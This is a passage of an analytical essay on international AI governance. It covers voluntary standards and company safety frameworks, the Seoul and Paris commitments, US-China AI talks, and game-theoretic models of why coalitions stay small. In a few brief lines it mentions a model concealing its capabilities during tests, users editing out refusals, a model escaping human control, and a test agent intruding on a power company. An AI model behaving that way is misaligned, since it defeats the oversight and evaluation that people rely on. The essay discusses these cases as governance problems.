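### Why companies adopt standards that nobody forces on them

Customers often ask suppliers for a certificate showing that they meet a standard. A hospital that buys an AI system cannot inspect the supplier's engineering, but it can require a certificate from each bidder. Once enough buyers do so, a supplier without the certificate loses sales. This pressure works best on companies that sell to large organisations and poorly on a developer that gives its model away.

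Insurers have a similar interest, because they must estimate a risk they cannot observe closely. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, argues that a useful standard would have to be auditable, detailed and current. Since liability insurers pay for what their clients do to others, it would also have to cover harm to the public, about which a management certificate provides little information.

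In court, a published standard is evidence of what a careful company would have done. Following it helps a defendant, who can still lose. In 1932 an American appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather forecasts. Most other tug companies did not supply radios either, and the court decided that the whole industry had been careless.

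Laws also refer to standards. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives some protection to companies that substantially follow a recognised AI risk framework, and European harmonised standards can help a company show that it complies with the AI Act.

### The best answer, or somebody else's bill

Political scientists have two accounts of how committees choose a standard. In one, experts look for the best technical solution and converge on it because they share training and methods. In the other, several solutions would work, and the parties fight over who has to switch, as with electric plugs.

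Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*, argued for the second account using evidence from radio, broadcasting, satellites and telecommunications. States agreed that they needed common rules but not on which ones, and power largely determined the outcome. Mattli and Büthe (2003), in *Setting International Standards*, accepted that losers bear switching costs but attributed the advantage in setting standards to institutions. Private bodies write most international standards, so companies do better if their national standards system warns them early and presents a single position. Their surveys suggested that European companies were better placed than American ones, whose system is split among many competing organisations.

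AI standards offer some support for both accounts. Work on vocabulary looks like a technical search, since few companies would have to rebuild anything if a committee redefined a term. Testing is harder to classify. MLex's *Singapore proposes global standard for generative-AI testing* (2026) reports that Singapore proposed the project on testing generative AI, and the draft builds on Singapore's own testing tools. If other countries adopt it, Singapore will have less to change than they will. But a country that already has working tools may also have the best draft, so the case is consistent with both accounts.

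The disadvantage that Mattli and Büthe found for American companies looks smaller in AI. An American body runs the SC 42 secretariat, and the Frontier Model Forum represents the leading American developers. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Forum told NIST, the US standards agency, that developers' own safety frameworks involve testing that differs significantly from the testing of ordinary AI. This is a fair technical point, but it also suits the Forum's members, because a standard that started from those frameworks would place little burden on them.

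A standard can also become dominant outside the formal committees. In the 1980s ISO and many governments supported a family of network protocols called OSI, while engineers were already using TCP/IP, which became the basis of the internet. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) uses this history to warn that if formal bodies stay slow, corporate platforms will set the standards in practice. By the time a committee votes, most users may already have paid to adopt another standard. ISO has not yet tried to write a standard limiting which models a company may release, and this would be the most contested kind because the losing side would have to delay its products.

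### The Seoul commitments and the Hiroshima code

Governments have tried to get such limits from companies directly. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced that 16 companies had agreed to voluntary promises. Under the text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promises to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable and to explain what it will do as a model approaches them. Each also promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risk below its threshold.

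Each company chooses its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate". The companies also promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025, but they may withhold details that are commercially sensitive or whose release would increase risk. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counts four later signatories in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, bringing the total to 20.

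The G7's Hiroshima code, from October 2023, covers similar topics in 11 broad actions, including risk management, security and public reporting. Companies do not sign it, but since February 2025 they have been able to fill in an OECD questionnaire about how they apply it, and the OECD publishes the answers. About twenty organisations took part in the first round. The common format makes answers easier to compare, but the OECD does not check whether they are true, and a company can describe a weak practice without breaking any promise.

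China's AI industry alliance persuaded 17 companies to sign a parallel safety commitment in December 2024. They included DeepSeek and Alibaba, which did not join the Seoul commitments.

### Whether companies keep their promises

Twelve of the 20 Seoul signatories had published frameworks by late 2025, but sources differ on how many failed to publish one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight, including all three Chinese signatories. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists only six, leaving out IBM and Samsung. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that Samsung has published a framework for on-device AI, which may partly explain the difference.

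Stelling and her colleagues also scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each company between 0 and 100% on each criterion, based on what its framework promised. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and hardly any promised to look for kinds of risk that nobody had yet identified.

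The low scores partly reflect a demanding benchmark, since aviation had decades to develop its practices. But a company could raise its score to 54% by copying the best existing provision on every criterion.

Several frameworks weakened over time. xAI's draft contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. A month earlier, it had released Grok 4, whose results on cyberattack tests exceeded the draft's thresholds.

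These scores measure written promises, so a careless company with a good document would outscore a careful one with a thin document. The scoring also involves judgment, and the scorers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped write G42's framework, which came third.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the conduct of 16 companies that had made an earlier set of eight promises to the American government in 2023 and 2024. They divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence up to the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately, agreed on 76% of the items and settled the rest with their colleagues.

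The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 83% and Apple, which joined a year after the first group, did worst with 13%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights from theft, although some may have had good reason to keep their security measures secret. Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated sound and images, partly because half of them made no models that generate either and passed automatically.

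Neither study shows that the promises changed anything, because a company could score well for practices it already had. In the White House study, the seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. The same selection problem makes the effect of treaties hard to measure.

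### Where standards and codes fail

The most obvious weakness of standards is that they are slow to develop. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* explains that a detailed requirement has to change every few months to keep up with the models, while an abstract one such as "best practices" lasts longer but gives auditors little to check. SC 42 published its basic AI vocabulary in 2022 and was still working on an amendment for generative AI in June 2026. The usual answer is to keep the stable parts, such as who may stop a release, in a formal standard and put the tests in a separate document that experts can revise quickly. NIST has also begun to write early drafts itself so that formal committees have a text to work from. Both measures should help, and standards are easier to update than treaties. But even ISO's shortest path takes nine months, which is longer than the interval between many model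 releases and too slow for frontier testing.

Setting standards faster would not solve the measurement problem. A standard can set a limit on dangerous capability only if different testers get roughly the same result on the same model, and they cannot yet be relied on to do that for most of the risks that worry governments. Stelling and colleagues add that a model might conceal its capabilities during a test. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) concludes that existing risk standards and safety practices are not enough on their own for frontier AI. Committees can still standardise how to run and report a test and set the pass mark later. China's content tests had pass marks because a grader can usually decide whether an answer is acceptable under the rules, but nobody has an equally simple way to grade whether a model could help make a biological weapon.

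Incumbents may also capture the process, since the companies with the most experts have the most influence over drafts. Excluding these companies would weaken the standards, because they have much of the knowledge needed to write good ones. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* proposes involving government AI institutes, which have technical staff and no product to sell. Giving the work entirely to governments would also have problems. The same paper reports that critics of the ITU, where states have more weight, say its proposals are low-quality and politically motivated, and that some major American companies have left the organization.

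A company may also produce documents without making its systems safer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists as unsolved the question of how to design documentation that observably reduces risk, beyond increasing transparency. Evidence from environmental management is mildly encouraging. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied more than 3,000 American industrial facilities and found that those certified to ISO 14001, a management standard much like ISO/IEC 42001, complied better with clean air law, even after adjusting for which facilities chose to join. However, those facilities already faced legal limits on pollution and government inspectors, and few frontier developers face anything comparable.

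Standards and codes cannot by themselves compel a company that refuses to follow them. The Seoul text provides no penalty for signatories that never published a framework or for companies that never signed. Buyers and insurers can put pressure on some of these companies, and laws can bind others. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, reported in August that three US states had enacted laws on frontier safety frameworks. California's law requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The fine also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vague framework is hard to violate.

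## Coalitions of the willing: how they form, act and fall short

A government that dislikes a proposed coalition can stay out but usually cannot stop others from forming it. This is the main advantage of coalitions over treaty talks that need consensus. Academics call the approach minilateralism. *New Multilateralism* (2021) credits the political economist Miles Kahler with coining the word in 1992, and the journalist Moisés Naím later made it popular.

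### The smallest group that matters

In *Minilateralism* (2009), Naím advised governments to stop seeking agreement among nearly 200 countries and instead bring together the smallest number that could have the largest possible effect on a problem. He called this the "magic number" and estimated it for several problems. For example, 20 countries produced 75% of the world's greenhouse gases, so the magic number for climate change was about 20. Under his proposal, any country willing to follow the group's rules could join once the group had agreed.

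Europe's passport-free zone grew in roughly this way. In 1985 Belgium, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to abolish checks at their shared borders, although the rest of the European Community was not ready. Easier crossings for their citizens and lorry drivers were what economists call a club good, a benefit that members share and can withhold from everyone else. Nearly thirty countries now belong. But the founders took ten years to open their borders, because they first had to align their visa and police rules.

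Naím's own examples have done less well. The G20 governments never concluded the trade deal he hoped they would make among themselves. The main climate agreement since 2009, the Paris Agreement, came from talks open to every state, although the United States and China helped by announcing their targets together a year earlier. The countries counted in the magic number are those whose agreement would matter most, but they often have the most to lose by agreeing.

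An effective coalition on frontier AI could need as few as two countries. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, according to a finding by the UN's scientific panel reported in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). All other countries share the remaining 10% or so. A coalition that includes neither country has to influence them from outside or deal directly with their companies.

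Naím expected the countries left out to call his approach undemocratic. Carnegie Council's *Is Multilateralism Dead?* (2013) gives the usual answer, that an unfair agreement is better than none when a problem is as serious as climate change. That answer is convincing when outsiders benefit from the deal, as they do when large polluters cut emissions, but weaker when the coalition's rules disadvantage outsiders, for instance by denying them chips.

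Opinio Juris' *Debating “Minilateralism”* (2009) objected that Naím and his critics had all but ignored questions of legality. A coalition's rules do not bind states outside it, and they may not legally bind its members unless those members write a treaty.

### Declaring, pooling and excluding

Coalitions differ in how much they require of their members. Some require only that members declare a shared position. A declaration can still show which states agree and give campaigners a public position to hold their governments to.

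Other coalitions share work among their members. Members of the international network of government AI institutes, for instance, compare their methods for testing models. Each member contributes staff and gets the others' results in return, and outsiders lose nothing. Sharing work suits coordination problems, in which everyone gains from using a common method.

A coalition can also restrict outsiders' access to technology. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan joined the United States in restricting exports of chipmaking equipment to China. Such restrictions can affect a country without its agreement, but coalition members lose sales, and a single large supplier outside the group can undo the effect.

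*Minilateralism* (2014), a book about economic statecraft, describes newer economic forums as smaller, less formal and less inclusive than the institutions founded after the Second World War. Their informality makes it easy to overestimate what members have promised, so the exact words of the two main AI coalitions of 2026 are worth examining.

### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026, two days before the Security Council's meeting on frontier AI, a group of leaders published a one-page appeal. The version published by the President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), lists 22 names from that day, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. A day later, Stanciuc counted 21 countries plus the Commission in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). She may have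 counted Finland twice, or another leader may have signed overnight, as the appeal was still open for endorsement.

Eleven of the 20 countries are European, including Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The spread is unusually wide for a coalition on AI safety, but Stanciuc notes that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed.

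The leaders ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and evaluation by qualified outsiders with enough access to judge the risks. A company can test its own models, but only a government can make testing mandatory for every company, and none of the signatories promises to pass a law that would do so.

The second request, to governments and regional organisations, is for common standards, shared reporting of serious incidents, and access to expertise and trusted evaluation for countries in every region. Most of the signatories are heads of government, so they are largely making this request of their own governments. It sets no date or budget.

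Finally, they ask UN members to build on existing mechanisms and to "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. This is the most ambitious idea in the text and the most cautiously worded. Someone would also have to define the thresholds, and testers cannot yet reliably measure most dangerous capabilities.

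The signatories only "welcome" recent initiatives and "call for" action by others, so the text commits nobody to anything. It may still have helped set an agenda, because seven weeks later the Paris Declaration listed it among the preparatory efforts.

### The Paris Declaration

Nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November 2026 (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Five of the governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) had also signed the Call for Control. The other four (France, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) were not on its September list. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

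This text contains real promises, though they vary in strength from one clause to the next.

| Subject | Who promises | Operative words | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common framework for evaluation and risk management | Everyone | "committed to establishing" | Who writes it and by when |
| Publication of evaluation findings | Everyone | "agree to publish" | Which findings count as sensitive and stay secret |
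| Compliance with safety standards | Everyone | "commit to ensure strict compliance" | Which standards national authorities will set or recognise |
| Models' capabilities, limits and known risks | Developers | "Commit to disclose" | To whom and when |
| Evaluation by outsiders | Developers | "support", "where appropriate" | Whether any given model needs it |
| Means of shutting a model down | Developers | "commit to implement" | What happens to copies outside the developer's control |
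| Common classification and reporting of incidents | Everyone | "recognize the value of" | Whether to do it |
| Confidential channels for whistleblowers | Governments | "commit to offer" | The form of protection |
| Legal responsibility for large-scale damage | Governments | "recognize the need" | The law itself |

The shutdown promise is probably the strongest, because it applies during training and internal use, whereas the Council of Europe's convention largely exempts research on systems that are not yet available. But a developer cannot shut down a model whose weights anyone can download, and several of the signatories publish or host such models. The developers acknowledge a related danger called abliteration, in which users edit a downloaded model so it no longer refuses harmful requests, but they promise no particular remedy.

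The promise of "strict compliance" is weaker than it sounds, because it covers only standards that national authorities have set or recognised. In the United States, where three of the leading signatories are based, the federal arrangements are voluntary. Tanner and colleagues describe an executive order of June 2026 that lets developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release and expressly rules out compulsory licences or permits. A company could therefore comply strictly with federal requirements while doing little more than it would have done anyway.

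The wording weakens most on incident reporting. Signatories say they are committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning, but in the detailed passage they only recognise the value of strengthening existing arrangements and of exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They agreed to a common format for test results more readily than to reporting their own failures, as one would expect from the distinction between coordination and free riding.

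The Dutch government published the declaration as a diplomatic statement. It has no secretariat, deadlines or penalties, and nobody has to ratify it. A company that ignores it risks criticism and perhaps tougher questions from a regulator.

The United States, China and the European Union did not sign, and neither did Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. Fifteen of the 20 countries behind the Call for Control, including Germany and Singapore, did not sign either. Including companies partly makes up for the absence of the United States, because OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable models in the world, have both made promises to nine governments. Neither company is headquartered in any of the nine countries, so for the most part these governments can enforce the promises only through their own markets.

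Some Chinese developers have begun to do similar things without signing. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Tencent published an 81-page document on its latest model with independent evaluations of frontier risks. DeepSeek paid an outside organisation to assess whether one of its models could escape human control. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases since 2021, in which developers had published a safety report for only 3.6%. If the signatories produce a Paris format for test results, a Chinese company could adopt it without its government joining anything.

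### A coalition of two

The United States and China could cover most frontier development by themselves. In May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an official dialogue on AI. Their governments had held no official talks on the subject for two years (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

Xi visited Washington in September. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), but each government included a short passage about AI in its summary. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages, which are almost identical. They establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and record an agreement to set up a communication channel for incidents.

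The American and Chinese texts differ slightly. The American text sets the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese text "in November 2026". The American text also uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese text keeps "AI". Stan (2026) had reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that both leaders agreed to use the new term.

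Neither passage explains how the channel would work. Stan notes that the White House did not define "incident", although American officials had earlier proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

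Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Thorbecke reports that China's official summary gave AI one line, which said the two countries should coordinate, prevent security risks and keep AI "always under human control". Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. He also warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

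Bessent went further on television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation. China's line on AI does not mention military decisions, so this understanding rests on one American official's spoken account. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

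The two governments have therefore promised in writing only to talk and to build a channel. These promises restrain neither of them, but they could still be useful. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company during a test that went wrong, a quick warning through the channel might keep Beijing from treating the intrusion as an attack. The channel also requires very little trust, because each side decides what to tell the other.

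Chatham House, a British policy institute, describes two obstacles to a deeper agreement. The United States sees no reason to constrain its AI industry through an international agreement when it can regulate at home if it chooses. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Competition over chips adds to the difficulty. AsiaOne reports that in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department took steps to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

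### Britain and the G20

Britain hopes to bring both countries into a wider agreement. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI deal during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, as Stanciuc reports. On 30 November the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) named the plan the "Manchester Compact" in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

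The G20 includes the United States, China, India and the European Union, so the compact would not start with the membership gaps of the Call for Control or the Paris Declaration. Eight of the G20's 19 member countries have signed at least one of those texts. But the G20 normally works by consensus, and Stan reports that the United States has asked it not to govern AI. Britain could end up with a text that everyone accepts because it requires almost nothing. Or it could go ahead without the United States, as most members did in 2025 when they adopted a declaration in Johannesburg despite a US boycott, but the coalition would again lack the largest producer.

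Burnham also has little British AI law to show the others. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that he wants international principles to come before a dedicated British AI bill. Waiting could spare British companies rules that their competitors don't face, but it makes Britain's regulation depend on governments that may never agree.

### A coalition of democracies

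Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a more exclusive group in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Ryan (2026) summarises and criticises the essay in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, written for the Toda Peace Institute, a research organisation. Domestically, Amodei wants independent testing of models above a set amount of computing power. Governments could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control, or that could automate research in ways that speed up these dangers.

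He proposes that democracies coordinate their regulation, share advanced chips and semiconductor technology with trusted partners, and restrict adversaries' access to them. Participation by every country is a long-term hope and not part of the initial design.

There is a good case for starting with a coalition. Governments that already share intelligence can exchange sensitive test results more easily than rivals can. The coalition could also withhold access to chips, which gives other states a reason to join and members a reason to comply. Restricting adversaries' chip supply could also give members time. A government may be more willing to delay a dangerous model at home if it does not expect a rival to release an equivalent one a month later.

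Ryan's main objection is that the dangers extend beyond the coalition's borders. A biological weapon designed with an AI model, or a system that escaped human control, would threaten people whatever their government's alliances. Verification therefore has to reach wherever the risks are, including countries the members do not trust. Governments are also more likely to follow rules they helped to write. Ryan notes that Amodei's essay mentions the developing world once, as a recipient of benefits, although many poorer countries have weak cyber defences and little spare hospital capacity.

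He prefers the nuclear precedent, in which states designed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and International Atomic Energy Agency inspections for rivals as well as friends. He acknowledges that inspection is not always achievable, since talks on verifying the ban on biological weapons collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. He sees this as a reason to start designing verification early.

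The objection shows that a coalition of democracies would be insufficient on its own, but it doesn't show that one would be a bad place to start. The nuclear precedent gives some support to starting this way. Eight governments, all outside the Soviet bloc, began drafting the atomic agency's founding statute. They then brought in the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil before a conference of 81 countries approved the text in 1956. The important question is whether a coalition that begins by denying chips to China could later persuade China to join. China might join to regain access, or it might build its own supply and lose interest. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese companies were already ordering few of the American chips they could still buy, as they tried to develop their own.

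Amodei has a commercial interest in this question because restrictions on Chinese developers help Anthropic. Other governments may discount his argument for that reason, although his interest does not make it wrong. A more immediate problem is that the coalition would need the United States, which has most of the computing power and has signed neither of the autumn's two declarations.

### Middle powers

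Middle powers could also act together without waiting for either superpower. The idea gained attention after Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, spoke at Davos in January 2026. Global Partners Digital's *The AI Governance Void* (2026) recommends that these states focus on goals they could reach within two years. Its suggestions include "red lines" for certain capabilities and uses, guidelines on transparency, and a standard way to report incidents. The Paris Declaration has since taken up transparency and, more cautiously, incident reporting, but it sets no red lines.

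Whether these countries can influence the frontier depends on their leverage. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, argues that they have more leverage than their size suggests, because the AI supply chain has many chokepoints. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. By Liu's figures, Germany and South Korea purify about 69% of the silicon for China, even though China is the largest source of the raw material. French, Israeli and Swedish companies specialise in optical components for advanced AI chips. Middle powers can also offer investment, data, skilled workers and large markets.

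Liu wants them to combine these positions into small coalitions with what she calls balanced interdependence, in which no member can easily coerce another. This is more realistic than each country trying to build everything itself. But a chokepoint can lose its value when its owner uses it. In Liu's example, South Korea developed domestic suppliers after Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to it in 2019.

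The Netherlands can also use its leverage through ASML more easily against China than against the United States. ASML relies on American components, and American export rules already cover foreign products that depend on American technology. Stopping deliveries would first hurt chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. It could slow the supply of new chips over several years, but it would not stop a developer from releasing a model next month. Control over a large market works faster because a government can make sales conditional on a test, though the developer can choose to stay out of that market.

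Many middle powers also want access to AI more than they want to regulate it. Chatham House thinks their fear of being left behind has made them less willing to accept strict rules. In June 2026, the Netherlands, Germany and the European Union joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. Joining may give them influence in Washington, but it also gives them more to lose from a dispute over safety. Chatham House cites the analyst Anton Leicht's view that coalitions based on what each member can supply may eventually prove stronger than those based on shared values. If he is right, middle powers would do best to jointly offer something useful, such as trusted testing, and attach safety conditions to it.

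### When leaders and governments change

An informal coalition can start quickly because a few leaders want it, and end when they lose interest or office. This has already happened once between the United States and China, whose officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch between the delegations, since the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials.

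In November of that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel ended after the American administration changed. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to how the channel was staffed. An official from the White House's National Security Council and an acting special envoy from the State Department had led the American side, and the envoy's post disappeared too.

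The 2026 dialogue has a similar weakness because it depends on a few officials. Bessent, its main public advocate, says that Trump ordered it. Regular meetings between the two presidents keep it going for now, and they expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A channel run by permanent staff in both capitals, with written instructions on what to report, would be more likely to outlast these officials. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that the September agreement also included faster work on military crisis communications, which could provide such staff.

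Coalitions that depend on a changing host have a milder version of this problem. Britain devoted the first AI summit, in 2023, largely to the dangers of frontier models. By the time India hosted the summit in February 2026, the programme covered almost every AI topic, and Global Partners Digital found the discussions too fragmented to build a broad coalition around a practical agenda. The G20 presidency also changes every year, so Burnham has until the end of 2027 to get the Manchester Compact agreed. The next host would then decide how much attention to give it.

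## Why small coalitions stall and what makes them grow

The coalitions of 2026 fit a pattern economists know from environmental treaties, which tend to have few members or require little of them. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, calls this the small coalition paradox. The usual explanation goes back to Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), which found that treaties no outside authority can enforce achieve little when many countries share the problem. The simplest version of the argument, in Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013), also works if states put effort into safety instead of cutting pollution.

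### Why the coalition stops at three

In a model of N identical states, each state chooses a level of safety effort q, which could mean testing, security or delay. The effort costs the state (c/2)q², so each extra unit costs more than the last. Every unit is worth b to every state, including those that make no effort themselves. A state's payoff is b times the total effort of all states, minus the cost of its own effort.

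A state acting alone considers only its own benefit. When it is providing q units of effort, an extra unit brings it a benefit of b and costs it cq, so it stops at q = b/c. Members of a coalition of k states consider the benefit to all k, so each continues until q = kb/c. Each member of a coalition of three therefore does three times as much as an outsider.

Adding up the effort and subtracting the costs gives these payoffs, in units of b²/c:

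- each member gets k²/2 − k + N
- each outsider gets k² − k + N − 1/2

A member of a coalition of k states decides whether to leave by comparing its payoff with that of an outsider facing a coalition of k − 1. Leaving gains it (k − 1)(k − 3)/2, whether there are ten states in total or two hundred. This gain is negative for a coalition of two, zero for three and positive for anything larger, so no coalition of more than three states is stable.

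Small coalitions survive because the remaining members cut back when one leaves. If one member leaves a coalition of three, each of the other two lowers its effort from 3b/c to 2b/c, and the leaver loses exactly as much from this cut as it saves by leaving. In larger coalitions, the leaver saves more than it loses. The table gives the results for ten states.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Gain from leaving | Share of the possible benefit |
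|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.5 | – | 0% |
| 2 | 10 | 11.5 | −0.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 0 | 12% |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 | 1.5 | 22% |
| 7 | 27.5 | 51.5 | 12 | 62% |
| 10 | 50 | – | 31.5 | 100% |

A coalition of three states achieves about 12% of the gains that full cooperation would bring, and its members do worse than the states outside it. If there were a hundred states in total, a coalition of three would achieve only about 0.1% of those gains.

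Other versions of the model predict only slightly larger coalitions. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, review three decades of this work and report a limit of four members in a common variant where each additional unit of pollution does more damage than the last. They also describe the objection that these models assume a departing state expects everyone else to stay, although its departure might lead others to leave too.

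This objection makes a large difference in the ten-state example. If every state can foresee the whole chain of departures, a coalition of eight can hold. A member that left would end up with 29.5 instead of 34, because its exit would set off further departures until only five members remained. But each government would have to predict the others correctly, and even then a coalition of all ten would not hold.

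### Penalties on outsiders

A coalition can also change the payoffs by penalising states that stay out. To keep k members, the penalty must be at least (k − 1)(k − 3)/2. A penalty of 12 is enough to keep seven of the ten states. Keeping all ten requires a penalty of 31.5, more than three times what a state gets when nobody cooperates.

Penalties usually also hurt the states that impose them. Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that this makes threats of large penalties hard to believe, and that large penalties are needed when cooperation is most valuable, because states then gain the most from free riding. Withholding advanced chips has this drawback, since the suppliers lose sales.

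Nordhaus looked for a penalty that would benefit the countries imposing it. In his climate club, members adopt a minimum price on carbon emissions and charge the same tariff on all imports from non-members. Economic theory suggests that a small tariff can benefit the country that charges it by pushing down the price of its imports. Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and simulated 44 versions of the club, combining four carbon prices with tariffs from 0 to 10%.

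No region joined without a tariff. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of 2 or 3% was enough to bring in every region. At $50, the club needed a tariff of about 5% to achieve over 90% of the possible gain. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring in everyone, because joining was much more expensive while the penalty for staying out had not grown. At mid-range tariffs, a $100 target produced a lower average carbon price worldwide than a $50 target. Nordhaus also ran a set of simulations that started with the original members of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and no tariff, and the coalition collapsed every time.

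In Nordhaus's example, the carbon price is $25 and the other rich countries have joined. Joining would cost the United States $8.2 billion a year without a tariff, but with a 4% tariff it would gain $44.1 billion. The tariff adds $52.3 billion to the incentive to join, of which $36.7 billion comes from the tariffs that the United States could charge countries still outside. A ban on selling chips offers members no such income, so Nordhaus's low tariff rates are a poor guide to how severe a chip ban would have to be.

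The results also assume that outsiders don't retaliate. Nordhaus proposes that countries amend trade law to forbid retaliation. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, reply that a promise not to retaliate isn't credible, because fear of retaliation keeps countries from raising tariffs.

Retaliation can turn steady growth into a tipping problem, in which states benefit from joining only after enough others have joined. Suppose each member in the ten-state example imposes a penalty of 5 on every outsider. If outsiders cannot respond, every state wants to join as soon as there is one member. If outsiders impose the same penalty on every member, a state wants to join only when six others already have. Below six, members want to leave. In Barrett and Dannenberg's model, too, retaliation puts the tipping point above half of the other countries.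 A small coalition that starts penalising outsiders may therefore provoke a trade war without gaining members.

### Treaties that wait for enough members

A treaty's threshold for entry into force can reduce this risk. Under the strictest threshold, the treaty takes effect only if all ten states join. A state that stays out would then get 9.5 instead of 50, which looks like ample reason to join.

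The threat is weak because the other nine would have to carry it out at their own expense. They would get 9.5 each if they gave up, but 41.5 each if they signed a new treaty without the tenth state. The tenth state can therefore expect them to carry on, and it would then get 81.5 for staying out.

A lower threshold can work better if it matches the tipping point. In the example with retaliation, suppose the treaty and its penalties take effect once seven states have ratified. A government then takes little risk by ratifying early, because it has no obligations if fewer than seven ratify, and once seven do, the remaining three are better off joining. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend this design, which doesn't require anyone to dissolve a useful coalition.

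In the experiment, German students played for money in groups of five. They could contribute to a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they contribute, and could vote to make trade conditional on contributing. Under one rule, a single vote was enough to impose this condition. Under the other, the condition took effect only if enough players voted for it to reach the tipping point, and those who voted for it then had to contribute.

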